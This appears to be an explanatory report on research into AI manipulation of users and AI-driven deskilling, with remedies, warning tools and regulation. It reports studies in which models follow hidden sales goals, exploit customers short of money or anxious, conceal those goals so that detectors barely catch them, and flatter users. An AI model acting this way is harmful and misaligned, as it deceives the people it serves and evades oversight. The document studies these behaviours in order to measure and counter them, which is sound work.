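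Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, built a test for such instructions. They first asked each model 20 times which of two options it would recommend to a customer, such as a $420 refund or a $150 travel voucher. If it clearly preferred one, they told it to promote the other. Each customer message also came in two versions, for example "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now." The method can therefore separate ordinary selling from selling that exploits a weakness:

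targeting = (rise in exploitation when the customer is vulnerable) − (rise when the customer is not).

Each rise is the change after the model receives the sales goal. Exploitation means using what the customer disclosed as a reason to accept or to pressure them into accepting. Across nine open models, which anyone can download and run, targeting was 10.4 percentage points for customers short of money, 6.7 for anxious customers, and negative for customers who said they knew little about the subject. Of 15 models, 14 promoted the option they had been told to sell. The other, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted it in at most 2.1% of replies.

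### Can an AI judge recognise manipulation?

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether someone who sees only the conversation could catch this. AI judges without special training were right at most 62% of the time on average, where guessing would score 50%. Models trained on labelled examples reached 79%. When the business had told the assistant to hide its goal, these detectors scored 53% at telling whether a sales push came from the business or from the model itself, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Training on several styles of instruction raised the score to 84%. A regulator's detector could therefore miss a style of concealment it had not been trained on.

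Two AI judges assigned the labels. When the judges agreed with each other, their labels also closely matched human labels (kappa 0.89). But this figure covers only the 252 of 300 replies on which two human annotators agreed, so it leaves out the hardest cases.

A high rate of agreement can also be misleading. In DarkBench, one judge matched the human label for sycophancy 89% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.27. Sycophancy was rare, so two judges who nearly always answered "no" would agree most of the time by chance.

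People don't always agree on what counts as sycophancy. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), three researchers labelled 24 pieces of AI output and agreed on sycophancy only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.11). They often noticed it but disagreed about how much agreeableness was too much. No AI judge can match human judgement on a question like this until people settle on a definition.

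Akbulut and colleagues checked their judge against 5,401 human labels on 499 replies, which is unusually thorough. They did this only for conversations about public policy, so their study can't show how often the model manipulated people who asked about money or health.

### Simulated users and real people

Many automated tests use a second AI to play the user. *CogManip* (2026) tests 15 manipulation strategies this way in 1,000 scenarios and acknowledges that simulated users may lack real people's changing emotions and ways of resisting. Simulated users can also change how the tested model behaves. In the DeepMind study, the model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated users than with real people.

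AI models also don't change their minds the way people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models using a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed it. Each model played the person who had posted and judged whether each reply would change their view. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some accepted too many arguments and others rejected too many, so the same manipulative AI could look dangerous or harmless depending on which model played the user. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals, which many manipulative tactics depend on.

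Simulations of users may be more accurate with better information about the people being simulated. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), simulated people differed significantly from real ones unless they started with realistic opinions. Simulations are therefore useful for finding out which manipulative tactics a model uses, but only experiments with people can show whether those tactics work.

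Those experiments also have weaknesses, mainly their cost and length. Gausen describes a month-long trial with 3,500 people in which participants wanted more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less, a pattern that a single session would not have revealed.

### Control groups and the ethical limit

The control group determines what an experiment measures. Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI can manipulate patients into choosing drug A. If the control group gets no advice, the measured effect includes everything the AI does, even useful explanation. Comparing the AI with a neutral chatbot removes the effect of having a conversation. Comparing it with a chatbot that argues honestly for drug A also removes the effect of ordinary persuasion, so any remaining difference comes from manipulation.

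In Akbulut and colleagues' study, the model closest to an honest advocate had a hidden goal and was told not to deceive, but it still used manipulative tactics in some replies. Comparing it with the model told to manipulate therefore shows the effect of adding more manipulation, which may be smaller than the effect of some manipulation compared with none.

Researchers can't ethically manipulate people into harming themselves, so Akbulut and colleagues used invented products and small bonuses, and explained the deception afterwards with a video and a quiz. Such experiments show whether an AI can influence people's choices when little is at stake. People might be more careful when their savings are at risk, or easier to influence when they are frightened about their health.

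Invented products also make experts harder to study, because a doctor has no experience of a supplement that doesn't exist and so is less protected by their knowledge than they would be with real drugs. Researchers can avoid this problem by using real drugs and simulated patients. They can also randomly choose which of two equally suitable drugs the AI promotes, which measures steering without making anyone's treatment worse.

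### Results that professions could compare

Nobody can yet tell whether AI affects doctors' skills more than programmers', because skill was measured by the number of adenomas found in one study and by quiz scores in another. Converting the results to standard deviations puts them on the same scale, but a loss of 0.2 standard deviations may be trivial among schoolchildren and serious among surgeons.

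A possible common measure is how much of the experts' advantage over novices people lose. If novices get 50% of cases right, experts 80%, and experts who have relied on AI 74%, the last group has lost a fifth of that advantage. Researchers in any profession could calculate this from a test of realistic cases. They would also need to count serious errors separately, since a missed heart attack matters more than a missed case of reflux.

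Studies would also need to record how much people used AI and what they used it for. Results from Wu and colleagues' logic puzzles suggest that counting requests is not enough. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* proposes recording whether the person or the AI did the planning, writing, checking and correcting in each conversation.

The same paper proposes a project that would link students' conversations with AI to their results on unaided tests, some given after a delay and some with new kinds of problems. The expected effects are only 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, so the project would need thousands of students. In one of two pilot analyses, a shortcut that sorted tasks by their first verb often classified them differently from human readers. In the other, 181 students did better on assignments with AI than on exams without it, but the assignments and exams differed in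 so many other ways that little could be learned from the gap.

This project is still a proposal, and it covers only students. Wang and Baiocchi give definitions that could apply to any profession, but they tested their trial design with mathematics and simulations, not on people at work.

### A study of skill and susceptibility together

One trial could measure both deskilling and manipulation in doctors who diagnose and treat chest pain. For six months, a randomly chosen third would work without AI, a third would use it for every suitable case, and a third would use it four days a week and work without it on the fifth. All the doctors would then see the same simulated patients, 40 without AI and 40 with its advice. Most of the advice would be good, but some would contain ordinary mistakes, and in 12 cases the AI would promote one of two equally suitable drugs.

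The third group is needed because doctors who use AI every day may follow bad advice out of trust rather than lost skill. If the doctors who kept practising alone retained their skill and resisted bad advice better than the everyday users, lost skill would be a likely cause. If both groups followed bad advice equally often, trust or habit would be a better explanation. Repeating the test a month later would show whether any loss of skill lasted.

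If the doctors' true accuracy has a standard deviation of eight percentage points, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in unaided accuracy from 75% to 70% with 72 doctors in each group. It could also detect a rise from 50% to 60% in how often doctors chose the promoted drug, if their underlying tendency to choose it has a standard deviation of 15 points. The two groups that use AI would probably differ less from each other, so comparing them could require several times as many doctors.

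Keeping the first group away from AI might be the hardest part. Many doctors already use it, and any of them can open a chatbot on a phone. The researchers would have to record this use and might be comparing heavy users with light ones, which would make any effect of AI look smaller than it is.

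## What protects skills and what limits manipulation

People keep a skill by using it, so every remedy for skill loss has them do some work that the AI could have done. This takes time now, and the benefit may come years later. Remedies for manipulation either warn the user or restrict what the company behind the AI may do.

### Hints instead of answers

An AI that gives hints leaves the user to finish the problem. The guided tutor in the Turkish school largely avoided the harm that the plain chatbot caused, though its users scored no higher on the exam than students without AI. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) reports a larger benefit from guided hints, which improved learning outcomes by 45% over the baseline condition with no detectable increase in the workload students reported.

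Hints can also be too sparing. *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (Eastwood, Denny and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 132 programming students to four AI tutors. Two gave short explanations but no full solutions, and two only asked questions. One tutor of each kind could see the problem and the student's code. Students rated the question-only tutor that could see their code 3.5 out of 5 for helping them finish, compared with 4.1 to 4.3 for the others. Its users were also the most likely to turn to another chatbot (23%, compared with 9% to 15% in the other groups) and the least likely to explain a bug fully afterwards. These last two differences could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that stricter questioning taught students more.

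A tutor can instead give more help when a student is stuck and less as the student improves. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026) compares such a tutor with a stricter one that could only withhold the answer or give it away. The stricter tutor gave away the full answer in 1 in 6 sessions, compared with 1 in 16 for the adaptive tutor. Students also showed distress about half as often with the adaptive tutor. These figures don't measure how much the students learned.

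### Telling people how they use AI

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tried to make people want full answers less while keeping those answers available. They had 704 British adults practise ten fraction problems and then take a six-question test without AI. During practice, the assistant gave guidance by default and full answers only on request.

After each problem, some people read a short note on how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. Others earned points with no cash value. A correct answer earned ten points if they had asked for no more than guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the full answer.

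| Group | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Test score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with notes | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with notes and points | 10% | 64% |

The two groups that read notes scored about 5.5 percentage points higher on average than the two AI groups that did not. This brought them level with people who had practised without AI. The result is tentative, because the interval for the odds ratio (0.98 to 2.33) just includes 1, which would mean no effect. The points had no detectable effect on requests for answers or on test scores. People who could earn points used the assistant less, but when they asked for help, they still mostly asked for full answers.

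Having the assistant without notes or points did little harm here, and the three-point gap could be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of that group ever asked for a full answer, whereas most of the AI users in Liu and colleagues' repeat experiment said they had mainly asked for answers. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to explicitly request an answer discouraged copying. But they had also told people that a test without AI would follow. Announcing a test may discourage copying too, and it takes almost no effort.

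### A first attempt before the AI's answer

A doctor could write down a diagnosis and treatment before seeing the AI's. The doctor would then get some practice and could compare the two judgements. The comparison could also expose steering, for instance if the AI keeps replacing the doctor's first choice of drug with one company's products.

*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites research by Buçinca and colleagues in which people over-relied on AI less often when they made their own judgment first. It also cites a study by Gajos and Mamykina in which people decided first and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation, but learned no more from this than from hearing whether they were right. The explanation therefore seems to have added little to what people learned from trying the problem and getting feedback.

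It is unclear how long the benefits of a first attempt last. In *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) had undergraduates attempt problems with AI support before a lesson. They conclude that this can improve initial understanding, but whether the gain lasted over seven weeks depended on how students practised afterwards.

Delayed help, which the AI gives only after the user has worked for a while, works in a similar way. In Wu and colleagues' logic puzzles, people who worked alone for longer before asking for help improved more, but they chose how long to wait. In *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026), students wrote hints for faulty programs before and after seeing an AI's hint. They spent more time than the other groups, and the analysis of learning included only 15 of them, too few for a firm conclusion.

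The main drawback of both methods is the time they take. If AI saves ten minutes on a case and a first attempt takes five, half the saving is gone. People may also try less hard when they know an answer is coming. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes a radiotherapy team that made the first attempt a game. Staff tried to predict the AI's treatment plan before running it, and whoever came closest won a free coffee.

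### Scheduled work without AI, and what airlines do

A clinician in the same study made at least one plan a week without AI and called it "sharpening the blade". Such habits are sensible, but they don't show how much practice is enough. In a simulation from *The enrichment paradox*, one AI-free day in five raised people's long-run capability from about 0.16 to 0.31 on the model's scale, and two days in five raised it to 0.53. These figures come from the model, not from measurements of workers.

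Aviation has the most experience with this remedy. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found that manual handling errors had increased, and its *Manual Flight Operations* encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when appropriate. In 2017 the FAA asked airlines to include this in their operating policies, training and proficiency checks, and listed Casner and colleagues' simulator study as related guidance. *Maintaining Manual Skills* (Werfelman, 2017) explains that crews are supposed to weigh the risks and choose the best circumstances for flying by hand.

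All of this is advice. The European regulator, EASA, also encourages manual flying but judged that the problem did not justify a binding directive. It tells airlines to consider the weather, traffic, workload and the crew's experience. ACT ARC, an FAA advisory committee, recommends a formal risk assessment before pilots practise on passenger flights.

The advice to fly manually more often may have had little effect. By early 2016, the FAA had not determined whether airlines had increased manual flying in response. *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), from RASG-PA, a safety group for the Americas, reports that pilots at three large airlines flew by hand for an average of less than five minutes per flight.

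The pilots in Casner and colleagues' study had more trouble with navigation than with flying by hand. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) covers monitoring the flight and managing the automation as well as flying by hand. A hospital that copied aviation should have doctors practise whole diagnoses as well as procedures.

Practising without AI on real cases can harm the people involved. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 90% of cases correctly with AI and 80% without it. Working without AI one day in five lowers the average to 88%, which means two more mistakes per hundred patients. The doctor can avoid most of this harm by making a diagnosis alone and checking it with the AI before treating anyone, or by practising on old cases with known answers.

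### Regular tests without AI

Regular tests without AI can reveal a loss of skill that good results with AI would hide, and they give people a reason to practise. Someone has to supervise these tests. In the learning-platform data behind *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), the signs that students were handing work to AI disappeared under supervision. Airline pilots already take regular proficiency checks. For most professions that now rely on AI, such tests are only a proposal, and employers would have to decide whether people who fail get more training or lose the right to work alone.

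Most workplace trials of AI have not addressed skill. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. Some pairs followed a structured way of working with AI and learned to treat it as a "thought partner", while others worked as they liked and got ordinary software training. Within one day, the researchers measured document quality and employees' experiences and beliefs, but not what anyone could do without AI. The evidence that hints and notes protect skills therefore comes from students and online volunteers, not from professionals at work.

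### Why people reject tools that withhold answers

In a survey of 330 students reported in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), only 3% wanted an AI tutor to give them the correct answer when they were stuck. But the most common message to the chatbot in the Turkish school was a request for the answer. Homework deadlines give students a reason to ask for it that a survey doesn't capture.

People also tend to prefer an AI that is easy to talk to. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) had 500 people try a flattering AI, a neutral one and a challenging one, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A company that sells a demanding tool therefore risks losing users to a rival that sells an undemanding one. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to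 Withhold the Answer* (2026) leaves to future work how much friction students will tolerate before they abandon such a tool.

If an employer pays to preserve its workers' skills, a rival may hire those workers and benefit without paying. Employers face the same free-riding problem when they train juniors. A rule from a professional body could help by imposing the same cost on every firm.

Some refusals are also reasonable. The woman with chest pain isn't training to be a doctor, and an AI that answered her with questions to build her diagnostic skill would fail her. Withholding answers makes sense only for people who will need the skill.

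### AI Watchdog

People who can't judge an AI's advice might still resist manipulation if warned about it. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a separate AI that checks a conversation for manipulative tactics. When it detects one, an animated dog beside the chat barks.

In one study, researchers randomly assigned 150 American adults to five groups of 30 and had them use a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. At ten set points, the chatbot used a tactic such as flattery, favouring a brand or claiming to have human memories. The researchers counted how often people followed the recommendations that came with a tactic and how often they flagged a message as manipulative.

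| Group | Followed the steered recommendation | Flagged the manipulative message |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing on the tactics beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Live warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Live warning that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible warning clearly reduced how often people followed the chatbot. In one choice between two hotels, the chatbot promoted the more expensive, lower-rated one. Half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13% of those who got dismissible warnings.

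The warnings did not lead people to flag more messages, and 80% of all participants flagged none. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising manipulation and resisting it are separate outcomes. However, the flags may understate how often people recognised manipulation, because someone who has just seen the dog bark at a message has little reason to flag it as well.

The warning with a written reply did not clearly differ in effect from the dismissible warning or from no help, although the researchers had expected it to work best. The study therefore doesn't show whether the extra effort helped or hurt. The researchers also cite a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three methods of making people think harder failed to reduce the AI's biasing effect.

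The study was small, and participants did not have to pay for the hotel. About a third of the dismissible warnings appeared when the script called for no manipulative tactic. In daily use, so many false alarms might lead people to ignore the warnings or distrust good advice.

### DISARM

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a tool that explains the manipulation in more detail. Each of the 488 American adults in their analysis chose a topic from those they were least sure about, then exchanged seven to ten messages with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to lead them towards a harmful belief. For example, if someone asked about managing money, the chatbot might favour high-risk decisions.

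A random half of the participants had DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, they saw a notice that it could be manipulative, followed by a short tutorial. From then on, a tag appeared under each manipulative reply. Clicking the tag highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic, and explained how the tactic might influence the reader and what hidden aim it might serve.

People moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction. With DISARM, they also trusted the chatbot's intentions less (3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0). Few confronted the chatbot, and only 4.6% of their messages questioned its motives. Much as with AI Watchdog, people could resist the manipulation without openly challenging it.

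This is a much larger effect than Salvi and colleagues found for "Sponsored" labels on e-books. A likely reason is that DISARM told people the chatbot had a harmful aim, while a sponsored book may be just as good as any other. But the experiment tested the notice, tags and explanations together, so the opening notice alone might account for much of the effect. It also had no group with an honest chatbot, so it can't show whether DISARM would make people reject good advice.

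DISARM also had access to a plan in which the chatbot wrote down its tactic and aim before each reply. It would not have this plan in ordinary use, since a company that hides a sales goal is unlikely to share it. When Smith and colleagues tried to detect the tactics from the text alone, an AI classifier barely agreed with human readers (kappa of 0.01 to 0.11), and the readers agreed only moderately with each other. The experiment shows that accurate, specific warnings can work, but nobody yet has a reliable way to produce them for a system that does not reveal its plan.

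### What Article 5 prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. One ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. Another covers AI that exploits people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both apply only if the practice causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

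The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on these bans in February 2025. They explain that the harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and that a system can break the rule even if nobody intended it to manipulate. This matters for sycophancy, which a model can learn from users' approval without any instruction.

The harm requirement leaves out much of what could happen to the patient. If an AI steers her to a drug that works equally well and costs €5 more, she has hardly suffered significant harm. Across a million patients, the same steering would cost €5 million. Akbulut and colleagues argue more generally that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society, which is one reason their tests also count lesser harms.

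Ordinary consumer law may fit this case better. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading consumers in ways that distort their purchases and bans some hidden advertising outright, without requiring significant harm. A regulator would still have to discover that someone had paid for the recommendation.

### Could an AI adviser owe loyalty?

Doctors and lawyers must put their patients' and clients' interests first, and they must disclose or avoid many conflicts of interest. These duties still apply when they use AI. A doctor who prescribes on an AI's advice remains responsible for the prescription, so she has good reason to ask who pays for the tool. A patient who asks a chatbot directly may have no professional who owes her any such duty.

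The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed treating companies that people trust with their data as "information fiduciaries", with duties of care and loyalty to their users. Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company that depends on advertising can't easily be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. A serious duty of loyalty for AI advisers might therefore prohibit a company from taking money from the makers of products its AI recommends.

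A duty to disclose such payments would be easier to introduce but probably weaker. Besides the e-book result, Smith and colleagues cite research in which people still gave biased advice too much weight after a disclosure, or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. A patient who learns that a drug company sponsors her AI still doesn't know whether a drug the AI recommends is right for her.

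### What AI developers promise

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets capability thresholds at which the company must consider stronger safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough that severe, large-scale harm could reasonably follow. Google said the addition applied its earlier research on how AI manipulates people. Akbulut and colleagues' study grew out of the tests for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google said did not reach the threshold. The published definition contains no number, so outsiders can't tell how much more influence a model would need to reach it.

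OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version, from 2023, had tracked it as one of four risks, and OpenAI had rated GPT-4o a medium risk in that category. The revised framework concentrates on severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions.

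OpenAI's argument is reasonable for political propaganda, where reach matters at least as much as the model's ability. But a tracked category requires tests before release, while investigations of misuse start afterwards. Later that month, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had already reached the public and, as Poonsiriwong and colleagues recount, excessively validated users' harmful or delusional statements.

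OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists harmful manipulation among the risks that makers of the most advanced models should assess. But the code, like both companies' frameworks, mainly covers large-scale harm. An AI that nudges patients towards a slightly worse drug could stay below all of their thresholds.
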